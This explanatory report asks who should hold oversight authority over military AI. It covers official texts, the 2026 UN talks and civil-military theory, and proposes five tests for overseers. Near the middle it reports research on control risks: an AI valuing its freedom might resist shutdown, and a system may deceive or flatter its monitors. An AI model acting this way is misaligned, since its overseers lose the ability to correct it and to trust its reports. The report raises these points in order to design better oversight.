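# Who should hold oversight authority over military AI systems

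## The decisions to be overseen and the people the rules name

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to guide weapons, sort surveillance data, recommend targets and draft plans. Governments that allow these uses usually require a human to exercise judgment, keep control or stay involved. Oversight authority is the recognised power to approve, limit, inspect, stop or punish the use of such a system. A drone pilot operates a drone, but the officer who can ground it holds oversight authority.

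A rule can require human judgment and still leave open whose judgment prevails when people disagree. Suppose that targeting software marks a building as an enemy command post. The analyst doubts it, the commander wants to strike, a civilian official has restricted strikes in that district, and the company that built the software sold it under a contract that forbids this use. All of them are exercising human judgment, so striking and refusing to strike would both comply with the rule. To settle the case, a rule would have to assign the decision to a specific office and establish what happens when someone else objects, and most official texts on military AI do not do both.

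### Three kinds of system

An autonomous weapon system can, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Russia's V2U drone is a recent example. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Russia deployed it in February 2025, and its onboard sensors and software reportedly let it find, choose and strike a target with no radio link to an operator.

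A decision-support system recommends or ranks targets, plans or actions, and a person decides what to do with the output. One example is the Pentagon's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence feeds on one screen and helps staff pick out targets. A general-purpose model, such as Anthropic's large language model Claude, is a commercial AI model that can serve many military uses.

One AI system can contain another. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), cites press reports that US forces used Claude through the Maven Smart System in the Iran war and used Claude in Operation Absolute Resolve, the January 2026 raid on Venezuela. ARI argues that the urgent concern is the spread of modern AI into many more parts of military work, rather than the older concern about fully autonomous weapons.

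The rules have not kept pace with that spread. The main American text, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons and expressly excludes systems that are not weapons. Software that ranks targets therefore falls outside the directive unless it counts as part of a weapon, even though a tired analyst may accept its list in a few seconds. SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, has asked governments to consider whether decision-support systems need their own international process. When states held separate UN exchanges on military AI in June 2026, Human Rights Watch (2026) warned that protection of civilians could weaken as militaries accept statistical outputs in place of legal assessment.

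### In the loop and on the loop

Soldiers and scholars often describe human control by a person's position in a decision "loop". With a human in the loop, the weapon attacks only targets that a person has selected. With a human on the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets by itself while a person watches and can intervene. With the human out of the loop, it does so unsupervised. Just Security matches the first two positions roughly to the Pentagon's own categories, "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains that those categories depend on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, not on how sophisticated the technology is.

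So a weapon can change category without any change to its hardware. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, a drone that the American firm Anduril has marketed with an operator "on the loop". But in a 2023 interview, Anduril's chief executive described a stricter practice, in which the operator makes the final call on each target. Whoever chose that practice did more to determine the extent of human control than the operator who works under it, and the loop vocabulary has no word for that person. It also doesn't indicate rank, so the human in the loop may be a general or a conscript.

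### The decisions, in order

At least ten decisions over the life of a military AI system need an overseer. The American arrangements in this list come from the Directive unless another source is cited.

1. Setting requirements. Someone decides what the system must do, how often it may fail, and what its user must be able to see and change. A note on a SIPRI briefing, which UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, has published, places the choice of human-machine requirements here, in procurement.
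2. Approving development. Someone decides whether the thing should exist at all. For most autonomous weapons the Pentagon reserves this to two civilian under secretaries and the second-ranking officer in the armed forces.
3. Testing. Someone sets the standard of proof and judges whether the system has met it. The Pentagon wants trials in realistic conditions, against an adversary who adapts.
4. Approving fielding. Forces receive the system. This needs a fresh decision because the tested product may differ from the design that officials approved.
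5. Setting rules for use. Doctrine, training and rules of engagement fix where, when and against what the system may operate.
6. Authorising an operation. A commander decides to use the system in one place, at one time, for one purpose.
7. Approving a target. A person accepts or rejects an individual target, or a group of targets.
8. Stopping an engagement. A person aborts a strike or switches the system off. Software may do it sooner: the Directive requires a weapon that cannot finish within the intended time and area to break off or ask the operator for more input.
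9. Investigating harm. Someone establishes what went wrong and who answers for it.
10. Funding or withdrawing the system. Someone pays for the next year of it, or takes it out of service.

Early decisions limit later ones. If the requirements don't include an abort link, no operator can stop the weapon after launch. Authority over requirements may therefore matter more than authority over a strike.

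Just Security describes a case in which the later decisions overlap. A brigade launches a drone swarm at a formation of enemy tanks that scouts spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. May the drones hunt for single tanks that seem to have belonged to the formation? The commander authorised the operation and approved a group of targets, but that group no longer exists. If the swarm then hits something unlawful, it is unclear whether the commander can be held legally responsible. Somebody needs the power to stop or re-approve the attack between launch and strike, and the Pentagon's definition of a target group does not identify that person.

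General-purpose models also change the usual order of decisions. The firm has set most of the requirements, built the model and run many of the tests for its civilian customers before a defence ministry has anything to approve. The ministry can test the model again and refuse to buy it, but only after the main choices have been made, and the firm can change those choices in a later update.

### Five candidates

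Operators use the system directly and are closest to the event, though they often have the least time to act. Commanders order operations, answer for their subordinates and can overrule an operator. Civilian defence officials are the ministers, secretaries and appointed deputies who direct the armed forces for an elected government. Legislatures write the law, approve funding and can demand reports or testimony. Vendors build the systems, know best how they work and may keep some technical or contractual control after delivery.

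### Whom the official texts name

Governments have phrased the human requirement in several ways. Besides the Directive, versions appear in NATO's 2021 Principles of Responsible Use for AI and the UK Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy statement *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*. The Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) held UN talks on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. Brazil spoke for 42 states at the talks in its *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025). The draft under discussion is the group's *Rolling text* (2025), in its December 2025 version.

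| Text | Central phrase | People it names | Decisions it covers | Candidates it omits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | "appropriate levels of human judgment" | Commanders and operators for the use of force; senior officials and officers for approvals | Requirements, development, testing, fielding, rules, use, stopping | Legislatures, vendors |
| NATO principles | "appropriate levels of judgment and care" | No office | Development, use, switching off | All five |
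| UK policy, clause on weapons | "context-appropriate human involvement" | No office | Identifying, selecting and attacking targets | All five |
| Statement of the 42 states | "context-appropriate human judgement and control" | No one within a state | Use of force in general | All five |
| UN draft, December 2025 | The same phrase as the 42 states | States, the chain of command, operators | Legal review, testing, limits on use, deactivation, investigation | Legislatures, vendors; civilian officials, except as part of "states" |

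The Directive is the most specific of the five, but its key sentence covers only how weapons are designed. The design must allow commanders and operators to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The sentence does not establish whose judgment prevails if they disagree. In practice, military hierarchy settles this, since a commander can give an operator an order. But another clause requires everyone who authorises, directs or operates the weapon to act with care and obey the law of war, so an operator who thinks a strike is unlawful has a duty that conflicts with the order.

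Someone has to decide how much judgment is "appropriate" for a given weapon, and the sentence doesn't specify who. Presumably the officials who approve the weapon decide this when they approve the design. Just Security reports that the United States told the UN in 2016 that it had left the standard vague on purpose, because the right amount of judgment changes with the setting. "Operator" is clearer, but the Directive's definition, quoted in Sari's (2026) working paper on target selection, doesn't specify rank or training: "[a] person who operates a platform or weapon system". In 2026, the White House gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the Directive.

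NATO's phrase closely resembles one in the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which the Directive reproduces. The American version has "DoD personnel" exercise the judgment and care, while NATO's calls for AI applications to be "developed and used" with judgment and care and doesn't name who should exercise them. NATO adds that clear human responsibility shall apply, but doesn't assign it to an office. This vagueness is understandable, because an organisation of sovereign states could hardly assign jobs inside its members' ministries. One advantage of NATO's principles over the Directive is that they cover every military use of AI, including decision-support systems and general-purpose models.

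British policy leaves open who should oversee the system. Human involvement can mean supervising the system live or setting its operating limits beforehand. An operator ready to switch the system off would satisfy the policy, and so might a staff officer who entered the limits the day before. The two have different information and different power to stop an attack.

The 42 states praised "context-appropriate human judgement and control" as a principle on which views were converging. They were endorsing a draft as ready for negotiation and had no reason to allocate authority at the same time. *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*, by the British campaign group Article 36, records that France, Germany and twelve other NATO members joined. The United Kingdom and the United States did not. Support for negotiating from the draft later grew to 76 states by September 2026,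 according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

### What the UN talks kept and lost

The December 2025 draft covered more of the military hierarchy than the statement that endorsed an earlier version of it. It required states to keep these weapons under "a responsible chain of command and control", with a human assessing the legal obligations. Those responsible for a weapon's use had to be able to anticipate and control its effects by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. A chain of command resolves internal disagreements by letting the superior decide, but it provides no way to resolve an objection from outside, such as from a legislator or an engineer at the vendor. The draft required "effective internal mechanisms" for investigations, so a state whose weapon caused harm would investigate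 itself. It also allowed a self-destruct or self-deactivation device, instead of a person, to stop the weapon.

On 3 September 2026, the chair of the expert group moved the paragraphs on human judgment and control from the open session to an informal evening meeting, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). He also said he had cut another paragraph to its essence "without dictating or interfering in internal matters". The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September.

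Press accounts describe heavy cuts in between. Yu (2026), in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'*, reports that American and Russian diplomats reworked the text during the last 15 hours and removed a requirement that the weapons operate in a "predictable and reliable" manner. IBTimes UK's *US and Russia Quietly Strip Ethics and Human Review Safeguards* (2026) says that human review of AI-selected targets was also removed. Both accounts are second-hand, and Yu's relies on anonymous sources. A week later, Austria's delegate confirmed part of the story on the record, complaining that important paragraphs had been deleted and that "a few delegations", which the delegate did not name, had made last-minute changes. The remarks appear in a machine-made transcript of a preparatory meeting, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

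The adopted report refers to "control and human judgment". Human Rights Watch (2026) had asked the experts to apply "human" to both nouns. In the adopted wording it modifies only "judgment", so on a literal reading a machine could hold control. Before the adoption, Türkiye said in a session transcribed by the United Nations that it reads the phrase as setting no new legal standard and not requiring constant direct human control at every phase of use.

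The report also describes the weapons it covers as systems capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Earlier drafts required the weapon and its technology to form a functionally integrated whole, but the final wording requires only a combination "operating together". In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the lawyer Aurel Sari points out that this could cover a great deal. In a network of sensors, analytical software and launchers, the part that spots a target and the part that checks it may change from one attack to the next. Software that is neither a weapon nor a means of warfare might then need a legal review as a component of one. If states accept that reading, some decision-support systems would come under rules that now seem not to cover them, and the people who run a sensor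 network or a targeting database would also be subject to oversight.

The chair of the talks came close to naming the right people when he explained that a "specific group of targets" counts as a human choice only if "the personnel planning, deciding upon, or carrying out the attack" determined the group themselves. That wording covers a staff planner, a commander and an operator but does not rank them, and in the case of the scattered tanks each might define the group differently.

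The review conference in November 2026 added nothing on this point. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that a majority of the governments taking part wanted a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. But the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, and opposition from the United States, Russia and others blocked the mandate. According to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), at about two in the morning on the final night, the draft text still said that states would "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both expressions. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

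The experts now have 2027 and 2028 to draft the instrument, and governments will decide only afterwards whether it will be binding. At the preparatory meeting in September, Russia's delegate said that the forms and methods of human control "should be left up to states to decide", and states will keep deciding them for at least the next two years.

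## Tests for choosing an overseer, from the study of civil-military relations

Political scientists who study civil-military relations, the ways in which a state controls its armed forces, have worked since the 1950s on the problem of who should supervise armed specialists. Air University's *A Primer on US Civil–Military Relations for National Security* quotes the best-known statement of the problem, by Peter Feaver of Duke University: the armed forces must be strong enough to do anything civilians ask, and subordinate enough to do only what civilians authorise. Overseers of military AI face a similar problem, because operators, commanders and vendors all know things that the overseer doesn't and may want different things. But these theorists were writing about officers, so their advice needs checking before anyone applies it to firms or software.

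### How far to leave the professionals alone

Samuel Huntington's *The Soldier and the State* (1957), still the book that others argue with, holds that a state controls its officers best by making them professionals and then leaving them alone. He defined a profession by its expertise, its responsibility to society and its members' sense of belonging to one body. As the Washington Examiner's *Democracy at Arms* summarizes the arrangement, officers run operations and tactics and stay out of politics, while civilians decide policy and grand strategy. Huntington called this objective control. Under subjective control, its opposite, one civilian group secures the army's loyalty by making officers share its interests or beliefs, and the army ends up serving a party or a class.

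Huntington (2012) also argued, in *Civilian Control and the Constitution*, a reprint of a 1956 article, that the American Constitution obstructs the civilian control its framers wanted because it splits authority over the armed forces between the president and Congress. Officers who answer to both can appeal from one to the other. Anyone who proposes to share the oversight of military AI between a ministry and a legislature has to answer that argument.

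Huntington defines a professional officer as one who obeys legitimate civilian government, which makes it true by definition that professional officers obey. *Agency Theory*, an article on civil-military relations in Africa, suggests avoiding this circularity by treating autonomy as a reward, so that officers obey because civilians keep leaving them alone. The historical record is harder to explain away. Huntington thought that the United States could survive a long Cold War only if its society became more conservative. American society instead became less conservative, through the civil rights movement and an expanding welfare state, and the armed forces stayed under civilian control. Atkinson (2023) finds a paradox in the same argument, since Huntington starts his book by telling officers to obey any legitimate government and ends it by recommending military values to everyone.

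Another critic, Ashbrook Center (2007), argues that the line between military and civilian matters is less clear than some admirers suppose, and that many officers have taken the book as a licence to insist that civilians follow their advice. But Hooker, in *Soldiers of the State*, calls the charge that officers overstep their bounds "badly overwrought".

AI makes it even harder to separate policy from operations. Suppose targeting software marks a building when it is 80% confident the building is a command post, and someone lowers the threshold to 60%. The staff get more targets, and more of them are wrong. An engineer would call this a technical adjustment, and a general would call it an operational matter. A minister might reasonably call it policy, because it changes how many civilians a bombing campaign puts at risk.

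*Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) summarises Elise Annett and James Giordano's argument that AI systems on Pentagon networks are "epistemic actors" that determine which data count and which options reach a commander. The term attributes to software choices that engineers and staff made when they set it up, but an officer can still hold full authority over an operation and choose only among options that somebody else's design has already filtered. An article from the Australian Army Research Centre insists that the profession of arms must shape AI and not the other way round. That is a worthwhile aim, but it requires officers to know that the 60% setting exists.

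The sociologist Morris Janowitz did not believe in a sharp separation between civilian and military roles. In *The Professional Soldier* (1960) he described armed forces that were coming to resemble other large organisations, as technology and administration took up more of an officer's work. He expected them to become a "constabulary force", always ready to act and committed to using as little force as possible. Its officers would need to understand politics and share the values of the society they served. Brooks (2025), in *Understanding Current Threats to Democracy*, reads him as favouring blended civilian and military decision-making.

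Feaver (2003), in *Armed servants*, complained that Janowitz offers no real alternative to Huntington on day-to-day control, since both rely on officers who choose to submit. Shared values are little help to a minister when an officer disagrees. Feaver (2025), in *Right or Wrong?*, partly retreated from this position, judging that his early work had been "right enough in theory but perhaps not in practice" and that three decades of American experience had shown how much norms and trust matter. For AI, Janowitz's approach would bring officers, lawyers and engineers together when a ministry writes its requirements, but it doesn't settle whose view prevails if they disagree.

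Eliot Cohen argued that civilian leaders should debate with their generals and then decide. *Supreme Command* (2002) follows four wartime leaders, Abraham Lincoln, Georges Clemenceau, Winston Churchill and David Ben-Gurion, who questioned their generals about the details that Huntington would have left to them. Cohen called this pattern an "unequal dialogue", in which both sides speak bluntly and persistently but nobody doubts that the civilian has the final say.

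Four exceptional leaders are a small sample, and an average minister who meddles in operations may do harm. American officers usually cite Vietnam, where President Lyndon Johnson went over bombing targets at lunch. Cohen replies that Johnson and his advisers fussed over targets but never seriously challenged their generals on strategy, which mattered more. The dialogue also needs a civilian who keeps up the civilian side. Hoffman and Schake (2026), in *Review Essay—A Wake for Objective Control*, recall that one book accused Jim Mattis, a retired general who served as defence secretary in the first Trump administration, of neglecting that side.

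Cohen's method carries over to AI fairly well, provided that the civilian argues with the people who buy and build the system. A minister would learn little from cross-examining a targeting model, but can ask those people how often it errs, on what kinds of buildings, and who chose the confidence setting.

### When disobedience pays

Feaver started from a less flattering view of officers than Huntington's. In his agency theory, civilians are principals who delegate defence to the armed forces, agents who know more than their principals and have preferences of their own. Agents are "working" when they do what the principal wants and "shirking" when they do something else. Even a general who fights energetically is shirking if civilians didn't choose the goal, as is one who exaggerates the cost of a mission to avoid it. *Agency Theory* compares the second general to a car mechanic who earns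 more from expensive repairs and whose customer can't judge which ones are necessary.

Feaver thinks that a general who was right would still be shirking, because in a democracy civilians "have the right to be wrong". On his account, civilians want the armed forces to do the job, but they also want to continue to choose which decisions to make themselves and which to hand over.

They have several ways of watching. They can delegate less, choose carefully whom to promote, listen to outsiders such as journalists and rival services, inspect for themselves, or take the task back. They can also offer lighter inspection as a reward, since officers prize autonomy. Whether any of this works depends on what the agent expects to happen next, and a simplified version of the model fits on one line. Let *g* be the agent's gain from shirking, *p* the chance that the principal detects it, and *s* the cost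 of the punishment to the agent. The agent shirks when

*g* > *p* × *s*

If *g* is 2 and *s* is 10, the break-even point is 2 ÷ 10, so detection must reach 20% to deter.

Most principal-agent models assume that a principal who catches an agent shirking will punish it. Feaver dropped that assumption because armed people are awkward to punish and often have powerful friends. Adding his point to the formula gives a third factor, *q*, the chance that civilians will punish an agent they have caught. The agent then shirks when *g* > *p* × *q* × *s*. If civilians punish half the time, detection must reach 40% to deter shirking. If they punish one time in ten, it would have to reach 200%, so no amount of inspection will deter it.

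Suppose an officer is under orders to have an analyst check every target that the software recommends. Skipping the check saves time and pleases superiors who want speed. If that gain is 2, the loss of a career is 10, and auditors examine the logs of one strike in twenty, the chance of detection, *p*, is 5% and the expected punishment is only 0.5, so the officer skips the checks. Auditing one strike in five would raise the expected punishment to 2, equal to the gain. A sense of honour, which Feaver counts among an officer's preferences, might also close the gap by reducing what the officer gains from the shortcut.

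Digital records make *p* easy to raise, but officers adjust. Coletta and Feaver (2006) argue in *Civilian monitoring of U.S. military operations in the information age* that when new technology lets a president watch operations closely, officers who feel they are losing autonomy bargain instead over how many forces the president commits to the crisis.

The same arithmetic applies to a firm. Suppose a vendor saves $2 million by releasing an update without repeating the safety tests, and would lose $10 million in future profit if the ministry found out and cancelled. The chance of detection must again reach 20% to deter this. Punishment is less dependable, though, because no court martial can try a company, and a fine falls on shareholders rather than on the people who skipped the tests. The weak point is *q*, because a ministry that has built its targeting process around one supplier's model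 may be unable to cancel, and the supplier knows this. A firm can also walk away, which a serving officer can't lawfully do. And a vendor that refuses a particular use under a contract that permits refusal isn't shirking, because the principal agreed to the limit.

This calculation fails when the agent is software. Suppose a log records everything the system does, so that *p* is 100%. If punishment does the software no harm, *s* is zero, and so is *p* × *s*. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) makes this argument about fines, prison and disgrace, none of which clearly affects an AI agent. Developers could try to build systems that care about money or freedom, so that threats would deter them, but the same paper warns that this could backfire. A system that valued its own resources would have a conflict of interest with its user, and one that valued its freedom might resist shutdown. *Guardrails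 Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) reports that in a simulated town whose AI agents all ran on one company's models, sanctions did not change offenders' behaviour, while a rule that blocked crimes beforehand stopped all of them.

Some scholars keep Feaver's vocabulary but explain the problem differently. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) still treats the official as principal and the AI system as agent, but describes the gap between what the official wants and what the system does as "technically induced rather than motivational", which makes correction the remedy. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) gives a more pessimistic account of detection, since a system may flatter or deceive the person who monitors it, in which case *p* falls as well.

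Developers can change a model's behavior by using penalties in training. But this training works by altering the model, much as drill alters a recruit, and developers do most of it before the armed forces receive the system. It gives a commander nothing to threaten the system with in the field. A government can therefore deter only the people around the software, such as the officer who switched it on, the official who approved it and the executives who sold it. It has to test and restrict the software itself, and stop it if necessary.

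Feaver confined his theory's claims to established democracies because the power to punish soldiers depends on their willingness to accept punishment. *Agency Theory* argues that a weak government can draw on outside organizations for that power, citing the African Union's exclusion of Mauritania after a coup in 2005.

### Always and never

Punishment comes too late when a single unauthorised act would be a catastrophe. Nuclear weapons are the extreme case. Before he wrote about shirking, Feaver studied them in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), a history of who controlled the American arsenal. A government wants its nuclear weapons always to work when a legitimate authority orders their use, and never to go off otherwise. Measures that serve one aim tend to damage the other. If only the president can release a weapon, an attack that kills the president may leave it unusable. Letting a colonel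 release it too reduces that risk, but makes it more likely that someone will use the weapon by mistake.

Feaver distinguished assertive control, in which civilians keep the means of using weapons in their own hands, from delegative control, in which they give officers weapons and authority in advance, with rules about when to fire. According to War on the Rocks, nuclear states have shifted back and forth between the two, depending on how urgent retaliation seemed. The Nautilus Institute's *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?* adds that some states may change posture mid-crisis to keep their forces from failing when they most need them.

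Between 1947 and 1962, the United States loosened civilian control over its nuclear weapons and then partly restored it. At first a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, held the bombs, and the armed forces had to ask for them. As warning times shrank during the 1950s, presidents transferred custody to the services. Dwight Eisenhower also authorised certain commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons if they couldn't reach him. In 1962 John Kennedy took back some control by ordering coded locks, called permissive action links, for American weapons stationed with allies in Europe. Nobody can arm a weapon fitted with one without the code, and later versions disable the weapon after a few wrong attempts.

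The services also adopted two-person rules, under which nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon. In an underground missile launch centre, two officers had to turn their keys at the same moment, and the switches were too far apart for one person to reach both. This safeguard requires no message from Washington and relies instead on two trained people being unlikely to go wrong together.

The lock was the cleverer device because it separated having a weapon from being able to use it. Officers could keep the bomb at hand, ready for a quick order, while civilians kept the code. But this works only if the civilians actually control the code. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, wrote decades later that the Air Force had for years set the launch codes of its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that a missing code could not delay a launch. The Air Force denies this.

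How much of this carries over to AI depends on the system. A coded lock can control whether an autonomous drone is activated, and designers can confine the drone to a set area and time. Recalling it requires a radio link, which an enemy can jam. Russia's V2U reportedly needs no link, which makes it a form of delegative control built into the drone itself. Cost also matters, since an army that launches thousands of cheap drones won't assign two officers to each one.

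Targeting software is a worse fit because it has no trigger to lock. Its influence comes from what it shows the staff hundreds of times a day. A second reader adds little protection if both readers trust the same list. Useful locks for these systems include limits on who can change a confidence setting and a requirement that two named people approve the change.

Speed limits all such arrangements. *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* concludes that nuclear wars are too fast and too destructive for any adequate democratic control. That is persuasive about the decision to fire, but much less so about how many weapons to build, where to keep them and who sets the codes, which governments decide over months or years.

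### Hired force, patrols and alarms

None of the nuclear custodians was a private company with other customers. Deborah Avant's *The Market for Force* (2005), a study of states that buy military services, divides control into three parts that people usually treat as one. Functional control concerns whether the force can do the job, political control concerns who decides when to use it, and social control concerns whether its use fits the values of the society that pays for it. A contractor may improve a state's military capability while changing who decides when to use it.

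Avant found that contracting tends to strengthen the executive in the United States, because signing or licensing a contract attracts less publicity and requires less help from Congress than sending troops. In 1994, for example, the State Department licensed MPRI, a firm of retired American officers, to advise Croatia's armed forces. The United States gained influence in the Balkan wars without sending troops and with little involvement from Congress.

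A contract can cover only what the parties foresee, and a ministry can credibly threaten to change supplier only if another supplier exists. These limits weaken the argument, made by defenders of contracting, that a ministry can set precise duties in a contract and replace a firm that disappoints. Avant accepted, however, that capable states manage contractors better than weak ones do.

Her cases involve trainers and armed guards, while an AI vendor may send nobody near the fighting. The vendor's position is stronger in one respect, because it can change its model's behavior overnight with an update, which a guard company can't do with all its guards. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) argues that the state remains legally accountable for military action while its suppliers shape the options, refusals and defaults that its officers work with. Keeping a human in the loop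 doesn't solve this problem if the supplier has determined which options that person can choose from.

A legislature can't watch everything. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes two ways it can detect problems. In police-patrol oversight, legislators look for problems themselves. MIT OpenCourseWare lists the typical activities as reading documents, commissioning studies, observing in the field and holding hearings, and notes that they are costly. In fire-alarm oversight, legislators set up rules that let citizens and interest groups do the monitoring and raise complaints. McCubbins and Schwartz used the distinction to defend Congress against the charge that it neglected oversight. They argued that its members sensibly preferred fire alarms, which direct attention to violations that somebody cares about and leave most of the cost to others.

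Oversight by alarm depends on people who may miss a problem, keep quiet about it or report one that doesn't exist. In *Learning from Oversight*, Lupia and McCubbins (1994) later turned the argument into a formal model, in which how much legislators learn depends partly on how hard it is to sound the alarm. Legislators set that difficulty when they write the law, so they may be responsible when no alarm sounds.

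Oversight that relies on others to raise the alarm is poorly suited to military AI. The people harmed by a bad strike are mostly foreigners, who don't vote for the legislature and can't tell whether software selected the target. Secrecy keeps out the kind of interest groups that would complain about a food regulator. Feaver's list of possible alarm-raisers includes conscripts, but a force that replaces soldiers with machines has fewer of them. That leaves operators, engineers at the vendor, allied officers and a few journalists, most of whom risk losing their jobs or being prosecuted if they speak. A legislature that wants to know about these systems will probably have to monitor them directly more than McCubbins and Schwartz thought necessary, or else protect the few people who are able to report problems.

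### Civilian control and public control

All these writers assume that the danger lies with the armed forces and that civilian control is the safeguard. Brooks, a law professor, disputes that either assumption holds today. She argues that armies no longer have a near-monopoly on the means of mass coercion, because cyber operations, disinformation and AI give comparable power to other bodies and even to rich individuals. She also argues that the boundary between civilian and military has blurred, with the CIA launching strikes and private contractors doing soldiers' work. She lists the senior officers whom President Trump dismissed in 2025, including the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the top military lawyers, and observes, without finding it reassuring, that "the civilians are most assuredly controlling the military".

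In an interview about her book *The State and the Soldier*, Kori Schake, a historian of American civil-military relations, uses the ethicist Pauline Shanks Kaurin's phrase "the unprincipled principal" for a civilian superior whose orders nobody can presume to be legal. Some people respond by asking officers to judge whether orders are legal. Schake is uneasy about that because it would put the armed forces' judgment above that of elected civilians.

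Brooks's argument is a strong reason not to use "civilian" as a qualification for overseeing AI. She points out that everyone outside the uniformed services is a civilian, including the chief executive of a company that sells targeting software. But her complaint concerns which institutions threaten democracy, and it weakens the analysis of delegation less. A brigade commander with a drone swarm is still an agent who knows more than the minister, and so is a vendor. The theory needs a better account of whom the overseer answers to. The Air University primer offers one by describing delegation as a chain, in which the public delegates authority to a government and the government delegates the use of force to the armed forces. An overseer's claim to the job depends on a place in that chain, whether or not the overseer wears a uniform.

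### Five tests

Together, these arguments lead to five questions about anyone who might oversee a military AI system. Each decision needs its own answers, because a person well placed to approve a design may be very bad at stopping a strike.

1. Knowledge. Can the overseer tell a good decision from a bad one? That takes an understanding of the system, such as how often it mistakes a school for a barracks, and of the situation, such as what is in the building today. Huntington deferred to officers because of their expertise. With AI, the expertise is divided between the officers and the firm.
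2. Time. Can the overseer act before the effect is irreversible? An official may have a year to reject a design, and an operator may have four seconds to abort an attack. Someone who would always arrive too late can still set the rules beforehand, which is what delegative control means.
3. Power to stop. If the overseer says no, does the system stop? The holder of a permissive action link's code has this power, and an adviser who may write a dissenting memo doesn't. A power that its holder can't afford to use, like the right to cancel the only supplier, counts for little.
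4. Independence from those overseen. Would the overseer lose money, promotion or reputation by finding a fault? A car mechanic who profits from the repairs he recommends fails here, and so does a commander who investigates the strike that he or she ordered.
5. Answerability to the public. Can voters, or the people they elect, remove the overseer for a bad decision, and can they find out enough to want to? An overseer whose work is entirely secret passes only on paper.

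The tests conflict. People who know a system well have usually built it, bought it or staked a career on it, so they tend to be less independent. The officials who answer most directly to voters are seldom available and briefed when a weapon selects its target. No formula resolves these conflicts, but the tests that should weigh most usually depend on the decision being made. For aborting an attack, the most important tests are whether the overseer has time to act and the power to stop it. Approving a new class of weapon leaves plenty of time to acquire knowledge, so independence and answerability should count for more. Someone who fails only the test of power can still alert people who are able to intervene.

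An overseer's score can change, as it did with nuclear weapons. In 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission did well on independence and on power to stop, since it held the bombs, and its commissioners answered to an elected president and Senate. It did badly on time, because the bombs were in the wrong place if war came suddenly. Transferring custody to the services removed the delay but also took away much of the civilians' power to stop. The coded lock restored some of that power without moving the bombs again.

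## What operators and commanders can oversee

Directive 3000.09 requires weapons that let "commanders and operators" exercise judgment, but it treats two different jobs as one. An operator checks an output, for example whether the building on the screen really is a command post, and then allows or stops the strike. A commander authorises the operation and is legally responsible for it. The commander also decides how fast the operation runs, how many people check the software's recommendations and how long they have for each. A careless operator can let a bad strike through, and if the commander sets an impossible pace, no operator can check carefully.

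The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional discussion, describes a night when the two jobs merge. At 0247, an Australian commander working with a coalition partner receives a recommended target, shown with a confidence of 0.94. The partner supplied the model, and the partner's intelligence staff spent sixteen hours studying the target. The commander has ninety seconds to decide, and the legal officer gets thirty of them. Nobody has settled whether the Australian standard or the partner's applies, and published Australian doctrine contains no procedure for this. The commander improvises one over two radios and authorises the strike. It turns out well, which the article attributes to luck.

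During those ninety seconds, the commander is one more person checking the target, and knows less about it than the people who recommended it. Commanders can do most of their useful oversight earlier. The article suggests procedures that a unit could adopt before it deploys. The operator would read out the model's name, its confidence and the source of its data, and the commander would acknowledge each one. Staff would flag any model that had recently changed, and riskier strikes would need a second person's approval.

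### What a commander answers for

The doctrine of command responsibility makes commanders responsible for crimes by their subordinates that they failed to prevent or punish. Articles 86 and 87 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions set out the rule. It covers commanders who knew of a breach, or had information that should have let them recognize it, and didn't take feasible steps against it. Customary law contains a similar rule, which also applies to states that never ratified the protocol, such as the United States. Commanders are also directly responsible for attacks they order. The usual standard is what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available at the time.

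This law is hard to apply to AI because software isn't a subordinate and can't commit a crime. An analyst who approves a bad recommendation in good faith probably hasn't committed a crime either, so there may have been none for the commander to prevent. But if a commander knows that one recommendation in ten is wrong and still gives the staff twenty seconds for each, a prosecutor could argue that the commander had all the warning the law requires.

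Devitt, a researcher at the University of Queensland, discusses a proposal that a commander has enough control over a weapon when he or she can meet the duty to prevent and suppress violations of the law of war. This is more useful than describing humans as "in the loop" or "on the loop" because the required amount of control follows from a duty that a particular person already has. The proposal would require commanders to understand a weapon's limits, limit where and for how long it operates, and add supervision where there are many civilians.

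Devitt also expects the wrong people to be blamed. Armed forces usually explain civilian deaths by pointing to a few "bad apples". Devitt adds "cooked apples", decent soldiers whose superiors put them where they can't exercise judgment and who then take the blame for the whole system. On this account, people deserve moral blame only if they understand the situation, can intervene and are free to decide. An operator working quickly through a long list may not meet even the first condition.

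### How often people follow a wrong machine

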